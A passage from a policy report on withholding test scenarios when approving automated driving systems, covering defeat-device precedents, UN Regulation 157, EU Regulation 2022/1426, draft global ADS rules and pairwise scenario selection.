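This is the most direct evidence that withholding a test makes tuning harder, because the same agency tested the same models both ways. It is an imperfect precedent, though, because the cars were already on sale when the agency devised the tests, so their makers could not adapt them. A manufacturer applying for approval today knows that a withheld test is coming and can prepare for the most likely ones.

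Clairotte and colleagues, a group of European researchers, developed a more systematic protocol for detecting defeat devices and used it to test 15 cars. The protocol alters the standard test, and they deliberately left the list of changes open to keep "a non-predictable character". The mildest changes, such as running the laboratory test with a door open or a window down, have no effect on the engine. If emissions then rise well above the limit, the car must have detected that it was no longer in the official test. Changes that do affect the engine, such as a warm start or a different temperature, need more interpretation because emissions may rise for physical reasons. A last category, "surprise testing", covers anything else that might be needed.

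An assessor could use the same kind of mild changes to test perception. Suppose the car stops for a red foam motorcycle, and the assessor then swaps the motorcycle for a blue one of the same shape, or moves it to another part of the track with a similar background. Neither change should matter to a system that detects motorcycles. If the car then fails to stop, the developer has probably fitted the software too closely to the original set-up, on purpose or through narrow training data. This comparison avoids much of the problem with ImageNet because the two runs are designed to be almost equally hard.

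A withheld scenario needs to stay secret only until the first run begins. After that, the assessor can repeat the run as often as necessary, provided the developer cannot change the software in between. Repeatability matters because a result that nobody can reproduce is a weak basis for refusing approval, and manufacturers will object to changing tests on those grounds. Clairotte and colleagues ran each laboratory test at least twice. For nitrogen oxides, they accepted the results if the runs differed by no more than 15 milligrams per kilometre, or if their relative spread was no more than 15%. For the motorcycle, the assessor would have to record the approach speed, the dummy's position and angle, the light level, the direction of the sun, the state of the road and the software version. Low sun is difficult to repeat on demand, and traffic on a public road is impossible to repeat, so a failure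 under those conditions will always be easier to dispute. However, if a car stops twice and then hits the dummy under the same recorded conditions, the assessor can attribute the inconsistency to the car.

Europe's other response to the scandal challenges the whole argument for secrecy, because it worked largely without it. The EU added a road test, with public limits and conditions, in which the car carries portable measuring equipment through ordinary traffic. The European Court of Auditors reports that by November 2018 the German motoring club ADAC counted 463 diesel types that met the new standard, which allowed 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road. Earlier diesels had averaged about 450 or 800, depending on their generation. Manufacturers knew about the test for years and prepared for it, and the easiest way to pass was to fit better exhaust treatment. A published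 test that covers a wide enough range of conditions can therefore achieve much of what people want from a secret one.

The road test still does not cover temperatures below −7 °C or aggressive driving, and the Court of Auditors warns that manufacturers may optimise their cars for the conditions it does cover. It suggests that tests of cars already in use go beyond those conditions. The comparable approach for an ADS would be to publish a wide range of scenarios and withhold the particular cases, especially those near the limits of the range.

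### Whether the withheld test resembles the road

Withholding a test does not make it realistic. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes in some detail how far an ordinary track test can be from what its designers intended. The researchers put Waymo's driverless system, one of the most widely used ADSs, through a selection of driver-assistance tests from Euro NCAP, the European consumer safety programme, and from NHTSA drafts.

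Many of the tests did not work as written. In one, a child dummy runs out from behind two parked cars. Waymo's sensors detected the dummy while it was still waiting, and the car slowed down long before the planned emergency, so the team added two more parked cars and blocked the gaps underneath. In another test, a car ahead swerves to reveal a stationary one. Waymo's car could see over the swerving car, so the team replaced it with a taller vehicle. They also reduced the gap in a cut-in test from 7.5 metres to 6 and then to 3. Waymo's car did not hit anything in any of the standard or modified runs.

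These results deserve less weight because Waymo, the developer, chose the tests, ran them, designed the modifications and reported the outcome, so nothing was unannounced. The modified runs still provide some evidence, since a system tuned only to a 7.5-metre cut-in might well have failed at 3 metres, and this one did not. As with the Subaru, good performance extended beyond the published values. However, no test exceeded 80 km/h, so the results are little evidence of how the system would handle a stationary motorcycle when approaching at 130 km/h.

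Waymo's difficulties also show how a withheld scenario can be unfair. Its system relies on a detailed map, and on the track it slowed down for a junction that was irrelevant to the test. The team deleted the junction and its stop sign from the map and covered the signs on the site. An assessor who did not know about the junction could have blamed perception for the slowing. A scenario can also be impossible to pass. If a lorry pulls aside to reveal a motorcycle 100 metres ahead, a car doing 130 km/h cannot stop in time with the braking and delay assumed earlier, however good its sensors are. The assessor can check for both problems beforehand by comparing the scenario with the declared ODD and calculating whether a collision is avoidable. After the run, the developer can use the full record to argue that the test was at fault, and the UN rules include a procedure for disputed results.

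The map also gives developers a way to influence a withheld test. Schnelle and colleagues warn of "tampering with the test results through the creation of maps", and add that a special map could make a test unrepresentative even unintentionally. A developer that must map the track also learns where the test will be. The assessor could require a map of the entire site, inspect it and forbid changes, and only then choose the location. The developer would then have a large area to prepare for.

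A more practical objection is that an unannounced test could be dangerous with a heavy car at motorway speed, but the track staff can know the scenario in advance. The assessor can rehearse it with a different car and, once the software is locked, start the real test at 60 km/h and work up to 130. Waymo's team found that the platform carrying the dummy car could not brake repeatably at more than about half the acceleration of gravity without damaging its wheels. A stationary dummy motorcycle avoids that problem, though a collision at full speed would still scatter foam across the track.

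Staged events are also hard to time, because an ADS may slow down early and arrive late. Schnelle and colleagues suggest using data from the car's planning software to trigger the dummy, which would make runs more repeatable but require the developer's help. A developer that supplies a standard signal for all tests need not learn which one the assessor will run.

### Leakage after first use

Developers can learn something about a withheld scenario even if the assessor publishes only the results. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) analyses this problem for machine learning contests. An entrant who submits many versions of a program and keeps whichever changes raise the score will gradually fit the program to the hidden data without seeing them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives an example from the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest.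 By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

Leakage through reported results should be slow in vehicle approval, where an authority might issue a few dozen results a year. The car's own sensor recording of the first run would leak the scenarios faster. Reporting only pass or fail would block leakage through results but not through the recording.

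Keeping scenarios secret after the test also conflicts with the replies to the other objections, because a developer can challenge an unfair scenario, or check that its competitors faced equal ones, only if the assessor discloses what happened. The EPA could keep its screening tests secret because it used them to look for suspicious cars and then built a case on further evidence. But an authority that refuses approval because of one failed run will normally have to describe that run.

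The practical answer is to use each scenario only once. The EPA took a similar approach. In Newsweek's *Why Volkswagen’s Emissions Scandal Could Happen Again*, one of its officials said that the agency wanted manufacturers to know the secret tests existed, as a deterrent, and that the tests "keep changing over time". For the motorcycle, four dummies, six angles, five kinds of light and ten places on the track give 1,200 combinations. The assessor can disclose the one it used and draw another for the next applicant. Many of the remaining combinations will resemble the disclosed one, so a developer that trains on it will gain some advantage, though less as the pool becomes more varied.

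## Who chooses the tests under current approval rules

Approval authorities have wide powers to choose tests, but the rules that grant those powers do not require them to keep their choices secret from the manufacturer. An authority can use its power in full, for example by deciding the angle at which the motorcycle will stand, and still announce the test by sending the manufacturer a test plan.

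Two regulations can already lead to an approval. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers lane-keeping systems that drive a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h while the driver remains available to take over. The European Commission's 2022 regulation covers vehicles that need no driver, and only for three uses: transport within a predefined area, trips along a predefined route between fixed points, and automated parking. The two regulations assign the choices as follows:

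| Choice | UN Regulation 157 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of scenario | Published minimum list, to which the authority may add | Published minimum list, to which the authority may add |
| Test parameters | Authority | Authority |
| Test track | Nobody named | Manufacturer and authority together |
| Road route | Authority | Manufacturer and authority together |
| Time of day and weather on the road | Authority | Nobody named |
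| Load in the vehicle | Manufacturer and authority together | Any permitted load, nobody named |
| Duty to hide the choice from the manufacturer | None | None |

### Lane keeping under Regulation 157

The motorway car that approaches a stationary motorcycle is a system of this kind. Annex 5 of the regulation lists the minimum track tests, including one in which the car must avoid a road user or object blocking its lane. The authority may add other tests within the ODD. For every test, the authority or its technical service selects the parameters. The regulation's examples are the car's speed, the type of target, the target's offset to one side, and the curvature of the lane. A developer therefore knows years ahead that something will block the lane, but may not know what it will be, exactly where it will be, or how fast the car will be going.

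The choice of target gives the authority its best opportunity to withhold something that matters to perception. For a motorcycle, testers may use a dummy built to a draft international standard or a real production motorcycle with an engine of up to 600 cc. They may also use other test tools that represent road users the car could reasonably meet, including vehicles that reflect radar poorly, such as those with plastic or carbon-fibre bodies. An authority could therefore test with a motorcycle that no developer has rehearsed with. It is unlikely to use a real one at 130 km/h because, under the regulation, tests must not endanger staff, and testers should avoid seriously damaging the car if they can check the same thing another way.

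A manufacturer has little reason to object when the authority picks an unexpected value, because the requirements apply to any combination of parameters within the limits the manufacturer has declared. If it declares a limit of 130 km/h, for example, it has already promised that the car will cope at 117 km/h. The manufacturer must also show in the audit that the car is safe in conditions nobody tests.

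This freedom may be temporary, because Annex 5 lets the authority choose the parameters only "until such time that specific test provisions have been agreed". Fixed values would make results from different technical services easier to compare, but every developer would also know what to prepare for. The UN effort to settle on about ten essential scenarios would have the same effect.

The regulation also bars the authority from picking only easy cases. The tests must include a "difficult" range, where the car faces an imminent collision risk. The regulation defines this as a collision that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. From 130 km/h, braking at that rate takes 130 metres. If a lorry changes lane and reveals the motorcycle 110 metres ahead, the car needs about 6 metres per second squared even if it reacts instantly, so the case is difficult. If the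 lorry reveals it at 50 metres, the car would need 13, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. Such cases belong to an "unavoidable collision" range, which the authority must also cover where the scenario has one. The aim is to check that the system does not unreasonably change its control strategy once it can no longer stop in time, and the authority may accept documents instead of a test.

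A developer can do the same arithmetic, and the regulation includes published guidance on classifying difficulty. With tyres that allow braking at 9 metres per second squared, the difficult cases at top speed lie between roughly 70 and 130 metres. The developer can practise across that whole range beforehand, but cannot calculate what the motorcycle will look like or where the sun will be.

Annex 4, which governs the audit of the manufacturer's documents, also requires the authority to have the technical service perform or witness tests of specific points that the audit raised. These tests may use scenarios from the published lists or others. The authority must also check a number of scenarios that are critical for detection, and the regulation's first example is an "object difficult to detect". For a perception test, this is probably the most useful sentence in the regulation, since it directs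 the authority towards the system's weak points without naming them in advance. In practice, the audit may reveal some of the tests in advance. For example, a manufacturer whose engineers were questioned at length about stationary radar echoes can guess that the track tests will cover them.

Two other features of the regulation make secrecy harder. The technical service may "witness" a test instead of performing it, and if the manufacturer's own staff run the test, they have to know where to put the motorcycle. The applicant also submits the test vehicle, which only has to be representative of the type, so the manufacturer can select and prepare the car even when the authority chooses everything about the scenario.

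On public roads the authority has more control. Under Annex 6, it chooses the routes, time of day and environmental conditions. The tests must cover different light levels, include difficult situations such as tight curves and merging traffic, and bring the car close to the limits of its ODD. They last at least ten hours in free-flowing traffic and five in heavy congestion, where the ODD includes both, or sixteen hours in all. They cannot end until the car has encountered every mandatory scenario. At 130 km/h, a car can cover up to 1,300 kilometres of motorway in ten hours, a distance that would be difficult for a developer to rehearse.

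The list of scenarios makes the route somewhat easier to guess. The mandatory scenarios, such as following a lorry or meeting another vehicle at an entry lane, occur on almost any motorway, but the authority should also try to cover recommended ones, including a tunnel, a toll station and roadworks. A small country may have only one convenient route with all of them. If a recommended scenario does not come up, the manufacturer can supply evidence from its own tests. Following a motorcycle is only a recommended scenario on the road, so for some systems the manufacturer may be the authority's only source of evidence on how the car handles motorcycles in real traffic.

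Annex 6 requires road tests to take place among "naïve traffic participants". Testers must keep visible changes to the car, such as extra cameras, to a minimum so that other drivers do not recognise a test vehicle and behave differently. The drafters had evidently considered that knowledge of a test can distort its result, but they did not extend the precaution to the manufacturer.

The current rules do include one safeguard that an unannounced test needs. Nobody may modify the car's driving systems for the road test, although the testers may switch on additional monitoring. This rules out a special version of the software for the test, but not a general update, released a month earlier, that happens to suit the route.

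### Driverless vehicles under the EU regulation

The European Commission's regulation covers a driverless lorry that runs along a motorway between two depots, but not a private car with a backup driver. It requires a test with a stationary motorcycle target, at speeds up to the lorry's specified maximum. The developer therefore knows the scenario, the kind of target and the highest speed from the published text.

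As under Regulation 157, the authority defines the combinations of parameters, and the tests it selects must sufficiently cover the scenarios, parameters and environmental influences. The collision-avoidance test alone has 14 variants. Most specify the target precisely, such as a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, but one calls for "one or more" objects that the vehicle cannot drive over, with a dustbin, a fallen bicycle and a fallen traffic sign as examples. For this variant, the authority can choose an object the developer has never tested on a track. A companion test checks that the vehicle does not brake hard for something harmless, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. Together, the two tests make it risky for a developer to prepare a vehicle that brakes for everything, provided that the authority does not disclose which objects it will use.

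It is harder for the authority to keep the test location from the manufacturer than under Regulation 157. The two choose the site together, whether it is a track or the actual roads of the ODD. Even without that rule, the lorry's manufacturer would know the road, because approval for this use depends on a predefined route. The authority could still withhold the hour, the weather, and the point along the route where it will watch most closely.

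In exchange, the authority has access to extensive information about the vehicle. The manufacturer must let it inspect the hazard analysis, including the treatment of situations in which the vehicle misunderstands its surroundings. An assessor can look for the weaknesses the manufacturer considers most serious and test one without announcing which. The manufacturer may prepare for all of them, which would be a good outcome because it would have to improve the system in all those situations.

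If an authority keeps its choice of scenarios secret, that secrecy ends with the test. The authority must record the parameters so that others can trace and repeat the set-up. The template for the assessment report has a space for the reasons behind the choice of scenarios, and the template for the results that accompany the approval certificate also lists the selected scenarios. These rules allow unannounced tests because they concern records, not advance notice. However, an authority should expect the manufacturer to learn which scenarios it chose, and should not plan to use them again.

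An authority could run the motorcycle test unannounced under either regulation. It could agree on a proving ground, take delivery of the vehicle, record the software version, and only then choose the target, angle and time, with its own technical service operating the track. Both regulations already provide for an identification number for the approved software, which would help to show that nothing relevant had changed, although the manufacturer defines the number. Neither regulation requires this sequence of steps, however, and the authority may also lawfully set the test parameters six months in advance, while the developer is still training the software.

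The European Commission's 2026 amendment for automated parking gives the manufacturer more control over the choice of tests. The manufacturer selects the relevant scenarios from a list, but the authority can demand others, and testers must place objects that challenge the sensors "randomly" in the vehicle's path.

### The Joint Research Centre's reading

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), a guide by the European Commission's research centre, describes a smaller role for the authority than the regulation's wording suggests, which is that the authority designs a test programme and carries it out. The guide draws on discussions among the experts who advise the Commission on automated vehicles, and was written for manufacturers, authorities and technical services.

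In their view, the test provisions refer to all the tests for an approval, most of which the manufacturer will carry out. The authority mainly verifies the manufacturer's evidence, by agreeing on the selection of parameters to make sure the tests are broad enough, and by selecting which tests it or its technical service will witness or conduct.

The difference between defining parameters and agreeing on them matters a great deal for an unannounced test, even though the wording is similar. Suppose the manufacturer of the driverless lorry proposes twenty versions of the motorcycle test, with various speeds, angles and light levels. The authority finds that none of them takes place at dusk and asks for four more. The manufacturer then runs all 24 and submits the results, and the authority picks three to repeat. The manufacturer doesn't know in advance which three the authority will pick, but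 it has known all 24 versions since the two sides agreed on them, so it can prepare for any selection.

This arrangement is close to de Gelder and Op den Camp's procedure. Both discourage fabricated results but not tuning a system to the tests.

The guide is hard to reconcile with the regulation on one point. Under the regulation, the authority "shall conduct or shall witness at least the following tests", which reads like an obligation to be present at every test on the list. Ciuffo and colleagues write that the authority is not meant to conduct them all, and describe it as selecting which ones to witness or conduct. There is a practical case for their reading, since the list is long, many tests have several variants, and attending them all would require a large staff. But it lets the authority decide how many tests to supervise instead of holding it to a fixed minimum.

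The guide requires the authority to do some physical testing, though the amount is discretionary. It also confirms that the authority may go beyond the listed scenarios when it checks the manufacturer's safety concept, and may decide which of these tests to run and how many. An assessor who accepted the agreed list of 24 could therefore add a twenty-fifth test, with a motorcycle lying on its side, without agreeing on it beforehand.

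The guide is voluntary and creates no new obligations, and the regulation prevails where the two conflict. The guide will probably still have considerable influence, because a manufacturer that follows it can expect an authority to accept its approach, and because it is partly meant to make practice across the EU more uniform. An authority may still withhold parameters, but doing so would depart from the practice the guide describes.

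Ciuffo and colleagues also see no need for further tests after approval to verify that the system drives safely in places its ODD already includes. This would remove one later opportunity for a withheld test. Local transport authorities may ask an operator to show that its service as a whole is safe, but should not repeat the approval. The approving authority also does not have to test compliance with traffic rules in every EU country where the vehicle will drive, as long as the manufacturer has evidence for each. Authorities may therefore have tested a lorry approved for a route through three countries in only one of them.

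### Confirmatory testing in the global rules

The new global rules rely mainly on the safety case, so an assessor first examines the tests that the manufacturer has already done. It may then carry out confirmatory tests to check that evidence for itself. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) described confirmatory testing in the draft as a "possibility", listed after the review of the manufacturer's safety management and the evaluation of its safety case.

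How much an assessor can withhold depends on how it may select those tests. In spring 2026, the experts drafting guidance on the rules had not settled this question. Three papers from late April, all titled *ADS*, show the disagreement. Two came from SAE, an engineering society that writes many of the vehicle industry's standards, and one came from the European Commission.

SAE's *ADS* (25 April 2026) would replace "trustworthy" with "accurate", so that confirmatory tests verify only the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing. It makes an exception for real-world tests, which nobody can replicate precisely. The change matters for a system that its developer has tuned to a known test. If a car stops for one foam motorcycle in one kind of light, and the manufacturer reports exactly that, the report is accurate, but a test of accuracy alone would not show whether it is a trustworthy guide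 to how the car responds to other motorcycles.

Under the same proposal, if the assessor decides during its review that the evidence needs additional scenarios or variations, it "shall" tell the manufacturer and request more test evidence, following protocols the two agree on. For example, an assessor who notices that the manufacturer never tested a motorcycle at dusk would have to point this out, and the manufacturer would then run the test itself. This would usefully close the gap in the evidence, but the assessor could no longer use that scenario to find out how the car performs in a situation its developer had not prepared for.

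SAE's *ADS* (2026) of 27 April gives the assessor more discretion. It too has the assessor tell the manufacturer about missing scenarios and ask for evidence, but the assessor may also decide that tested scenarios need variations, to verify that the manufacturer's evidence is representative. The variations may change the starting conditions, the range of a parameter or the assumed environment, and may go to the edge of the ODD or beyond. They should be reasonable and within the abilities of the test tools, and the assessor must be able to compare the outcome with the manufacturer's results or with the behaviour expected of the system.

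Variations of this kind are well suited to an unannounced test because they would allow mild changes, such as swapping a red motorcycle for a blue one. The proposal, as summarised, does not require the assessor to keep such a variation secret. If the agreed protocols had to specify each variation, the manufacturer would know them all.

The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) of 30 April is the most explicit about how an assessor should choose scenarios. The choice depends on the system's function, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case, and the assessor may also consider the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. This would let the assessor design a test that could disprove a specific claim, such as that the car detects stationary motorcycles in time to stop from 130 km/h, whether or not the manufacturer has run a similar test. The tests may again lie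 within, at the edge of or outside the ODD. A test outside it might check that the car does not start driving, or stops safely, when fog is thicker than its declared conditions allow.

The Commission's paper also allows confirmatory tests in simulation, provided that they stay within the simulator's scope and capability. Simulation is a weak option for testing perception because simulators represent some sensor effects poorly. Simulated tests may also be hard to keep secret. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, the manufacturer's engineers may have to set up the run, or could at least read about it in the logs.

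None of the three proposals, as summarised, would require an assessor to withhold anything, but they differ in how much they would require or encourage the assessor to disclose. An assessor who wanted to reconcile them could tell the manufacturer about gaps in general terms ("no evidence for motorcycles in poor light"), wait for the new evidence, and then test that scenario with undisclosed details. The manufacturer would have a fair chance to extend its testing, and the test could still reveal something new.

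### When the assessor's result looks like a failure

A confirmatory test can go badly for the car, for the test or for both, so the drafters also had to decide what happens next. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal from August issued through the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the vehicle forum, sets out a procedure:

1. The assessor gives its results to the manufacturer for review, as the regulation itself foresees.
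2. The manufacturer conducts the same tests.
3. If its results agree with the assessor's, it develops a remedy and gives the assessor evidence that the remedy works.
4. If its results differ, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do.

The procedure protects manufacturers against bad tests, such as the one in which Waymo's car slowed for an irrelevant junction. Reviewers who know the system would have found the cause within hours.

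It works less well for faults that appear only some of the time, which are common in perception. Suppose a car fails to detect the motorcycle in one run out of five. If the assessor happens to see the failure and the manufacturer then repeats the test three times, all three repeats will succeed about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The two sides would then be discussing a discrepancy even though both sets of results were correct. The assessor would be in a stronger position if it had repeated the run itself before handing over the results and had a recording of the object list with the motorcycle missing.

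The conditions may also be hard to reproduce. If a manufacturer repeats a dusk test a month later, on its own track and under a clear sky, it has not really run the same test, but the difference may not appear in a short report. The procedure gives both sides a reason to want the original conditions recorded in as much detail as possible.

The main drawback of the proposed procedure is the loss of secrecy. To repeat the test, the manufacturer must learn everything about it, including what the assessor had withheld. The manufacturer then uses that knowledge to develop a remedy and supplies the evidence that the remedy works. If the car missed a motorcycle, the easiest remedy is to add many pictures of that motorcycle, in the same light, to the training data. The car will then pass the same test but may have improved very little otherwise. An assessor can guard against this by using a different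 motorcycle or time of day in the final check. The procedure, as summarised, neither requires nor excludes such a change, so its use would depend on what the two sides agree.

### Legal status in December 2026

UN Regulation 157 and the EU's 2022 regulation are in force. The new UN regulation, to be numbered 185, is not, because countries can object to it until the end of January 2027. According to the United Nations, it will enter into force on the day it counts as adopted. It will not then bind countries that have objected, or those that accept it but give notice that they will not begin to apply it on that date.

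According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the working party on automated vehicles asked in September for a revised draft of the guidance on confirmatory testing to go to the forum for consideration in November and possible adoption in March 2027. Some countries had wanted to finish sooner, but others warned that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations. The regulation could therefore apply for a month or more before the forum adopts official guidance on how assessors should select tests. The first assessors to apply the regulation may have to decide for themselves how much to tell the applicant.

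Because of mutual recognition, approval authorities' decisions will have effects beyond their own countries. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from elsewhere. The United Kingdom replied that they apply only to authorities that grant one. Australia is a party to the agreement but issues no type approvals, so any approval it accepts rests on tests that another country's authority chose.

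The lack of a duty to conceal test details matters more than it would in a purely national system, because a manufacturer can usually choose the authority to which it applies. An authority that chooses its own motorcycle on the morning of the test and one that sends the manufacturer the full test plan well in advance can both comply with the rules, and their certificates give access to the same markets. A manufacturer in a hurry therefore has a reason to prefer the second. A common rule on what to withhold, and until when, would remove that incentive, but the proposals for the guidance document do not contain one.

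NHTSA explained in January that the companion regulation under the 1998 agreement needed only the forum's vote to become an official global regulation, but it still needs national adoption. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no assessor selects a confirmatory test before sale. Consumer Reports urged NHTSA, if it adopts safety cases, to evaluate their claims itself or require independent experts to do so, because safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". It did not ask for the evaluators to keep their tests secret. It also reported strong public support for testing perception. In a December 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one.

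China has gone further towards a national rule. In January, its representative told the UN working party that the Chinese regulation builds on the draft global one, with additional and more detailed provisions to fit the national system. The added detail could hinder unannounced testing if it lists fixed speeds and targets, because developers would know what to rehearse. It could help if it sets out how and when the assessor draws its test cases, which the UN and EU texts do not.

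## Deriving tests from the operational design domain

Test designers have to choose tests from the operational design domain (ODD) that the manufacturer declares. The European Commission's 2022 regulation defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function". These can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and on the kinds of road and traffic that must be present or absent. Under UNECE's wording for the global rules, each feature of the system has its own ODD, so a car that can drive itself on motorways and park itself has two ODDs and needs tests for each.

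The manufacturer sets the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), but the system must detect when it reaches them. The EU regulation lists conditions that the system must recognise for itself: rain and snow, fog, time of day, light intensity, lane markings, the category of road and, where relevant, the geographical area. Detecting these limits is therefore partly a perception task, and an assessor can test it like any other.

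### What a declaration contains

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global rules, groups the required attributes under geography, road, environment, and other road users and traffic. For the motorway system, a declaration might look like this:

| Attribute | Declared limit | Consequence for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Motorways in Germany and Austria | Signs and markings of both countries |
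| Road | Separate carriageways, painted lanes | No junctions or oncoming traffic, but some worn markings |
| Speed | Up to 130 km/h | Tests up to and including 130 km/h |
| Light | Day, dusk and night | Unlit road at night, low sun |
| Weather | Dry, rain up to 10 mm an hour, mist with at least 200 metres' visibility | Tests just below and just above each limit |
| Road users | All vehicles allowed on motorways, and people on foot after a breakdown | Motorcycles, lorries, stranded drivers |

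An assessor can test above and below a numerical limit, such as 10 mm of rain an hour. But if the declaration permits only "light rain", the manufacturer can argue after a failure that the rain was too heavy.

### From conditions to scenarios

An appendix to the EU regulation explains how to turn such a declaration into scenarios. The manufacturer lists the objects that can occur in the ODD, what each can do, and then how the system should respond. The regulation's example objects include lorries, pedestrians, animals, debris and shopping carts. For the motorway system, the manufacturer would delete the cyclist on the pavement and keep the stopped vehicle, to which the system should respond with "decelerate, stop".

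At this stage the scenario has no numbers, and engineers call it a functional scenario. It becomes a logical scenario once each parameter has a range, such as an approach speed of 50 to 130 km/h. Engineers can run it only once each parameter has a single value, which makes it a concrete scenario.

The regulation also classifies scenarios as nominal, critical or failure, depending on what the system must handle. Following a motorcycle in light traffic is a nominal scenario. If a lorry pulls aside and reveals a stationary motorcycle against a low sun, the scenario is critical. A failure scenario might use the same stretch of road with a camera that has stopped working.

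Scenarios can come from recorded traffic and accidents or from experts who reason about what could go wrong. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) argues that recordings alone are not enough. However much data a developer collects, the next kilometre may contain something new. A shared database that stores only images and vehicle paths may also omit whatever made a system misread its surroundings. A record of a motorcycle's path, for instance, does not include how much of a lidar pulse the motorcycle's paint reflected.

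Expert lists have gaps too. DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024) describes a seminar where French administrations and technical organisations drew up lists of scenarios that went beyond those already in circulation. DGITM concedes that there is no way to verify that a method of generating scenarios has left none out. But it says that if a manufacturer has ignored a scenario that is on a published list and within its ODD, an authority may reasonably suspect that the manufacturer has overlooked others.

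A test organisation can also start from existing tests. *Minimum Critical Test Scenario Set Selection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, describes a database of more than 1,000 test runs from regulations, standards and Euro NCAP protocols. The manufacturer answers a questionnaire about the vehicle, such as whether it uses motorways, changes lanes or reverses by itself. Software then scores how closely each run matches the answers and removes near-duplicates. In trials on real projects, the selection agreed well with experts' choices and added relevant cases they had missed.

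This saves a good deal of work, since planners often make such selections by intuition. But all the runs come from published protocols, so a developer could assemble much the same database, answer the questionnaire and predict which runs would be selected. An assessor who wants an unannounced test would have to alter those runs.

### Ranges and exclusions

The manufacturer has to justify its parameter ranges with evidence, such as measured driving behaviour or accident records. Under the EU regulation, the ranges for critical scenarios should not be limited to values already observed. For example, because motorcycles can fall over, the range should include one lying on its side even if every stationary motorcycle in the records was upright.

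The regulation fixes some limits itself. When another vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above a threshold that depends on the closing speed. For a vehicle whose occupants all wear seat belts, the published thresholds correspond to

threshold = closing speed ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 ÷ 2

with speed in metres per second and the result in seconds. The formula assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.1 seconds, and a further 0.3 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. At a closing speed of 50 km/h the threshold is 1.41 seconds. The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. Tests have to include cut-ins on both sides of the threshold, so the range extends beyond what the system can be expected to avoid.

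Planners next remove combinations that cannot occur, such as a dry road in heavy rain or low sun at midnight. They also remove combinations that the ODD excludes and some that the track cannot stage. They should record the reason for each deletion, because it determines what evidence is still needed. Impossible combinations need no evidence. But if the track cannot produce mist, the manufacturer has to show by other means that the system copes with a motorcycle standing in mist, because vehicles will still encounter this on real motorways.

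### 540 combinations and 20 tests

Even a short list of values gives too many tests to run. Suppose an assessor plans tests with a stationary object in the lane, using these values:

- Speed: 50, 70, 90, 110 or 130 km/h
- Light: day, dusk or night
- Weather: dry, rain or mist
- Target: motorcycle, car, pedestrian or loose tyre
- Position in the lane: left, centre or right

That makes 5 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 540 combinations. At 15 minutes each, running every combination once would take 135 hours of track time, excluding time spent waiting for rain.

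Pairwise selection, a method from software testing, cuts this number sharply. It rests on the assumption that most faults depend on one condition or on two together, so it requires every pair of values to occur in at least one test. There are 128 pairs here, such as "night and rain" or "motorcycle and 130 km/h", and each test contains ten of them. The plan needs at least 20 tests, because speed and target alone form 5 × 4 = 20 pairs and a test can contain only one of those. Twenty are also enough, as this plan shows:

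| Speed | Motorcycle | Car | Pedestrian | Loose tyre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | Day, dry, left | Dusk, mist, left | Night, rain, centre | Day, dry, right |
| 70 km/h | Dusk, rain, centre | Night, dry, left | Day, mist, centre | Dusk, rain, right |
| 90 km/h | Night, mist, right | Day, rain, left | Dusk, dry, centre | Night, mist, left |
| 110 km/h | Day, dry, right | Dusk, mist, centre | Night, rain, left | Day, dry, centre |
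| 130 km/h | Dusk, rain, left | Night, dry, right | Day, mist, right | Dusk, rain, centre |

Every row and every column contains all three light levels, all three kinds of weather and all three positions.

The plan can miss faults that need three conditions at once. It includes a motorcycle at night, a motorcycle in rain, and rain at night, but no motorcycle at night in rain. The values form 450 triples, and 20 tests can cover at most 200 of them, so any plan of this size misses at least 250. Covering every triple would take at least 60 tests. Missing these combinations is a serious weakness in testing perception, where faults can easily depend on three conditions, such as a dark object, a wet road and headlight glare.

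The plan also has only one test with a motorcycle at 130 km/h. If the car fails it, the result alone does not show whether the speed, the dusk, the rain or the position caused the failure. One pass is also weak evidence about a fault that appears only in some runs. An assessor can reasonably use the 20 tests as a base and add the scenarios that the safety case relies on most.

Deleting the tests that an exclusion rules out can also leave pairs untested that the ODD still allows. Suppose the manufacturer limits the system to 100 km/h in rain. This removes 72 of the 540 combinations and rules out three of the 20 tests, one of which is the only test with a motorcycle at 130 km/h. If the assessor changes the weather from rain to dry in all three instead of deleting them, the tests still cover every pair that the ODD allows.

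Pairwise plans suit unannounced testing. If the assessor swaps two labels throughout, such as "motorcycle" and "car", this produces a different plan that covers the pairs equally well. With no exclusions, there are up to 622,080 ways to relabel this plan, and the assessor can draw one at random once the developer has locked the software. A developer who knows the method and all the values still cannot tell which 20 of the 540 combinations will be tested.

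### Tests inside, at the edge of and outside the domain

DGITM suggests a way to focus testing on hard cases. For each family of scenarios, the manufacturer identifies a "severity envelope", the scenarios severe enough that a system that responds safely to them will also respond safely to all the milder ones. The assessor can then draw concrete tests at random from the envelope.

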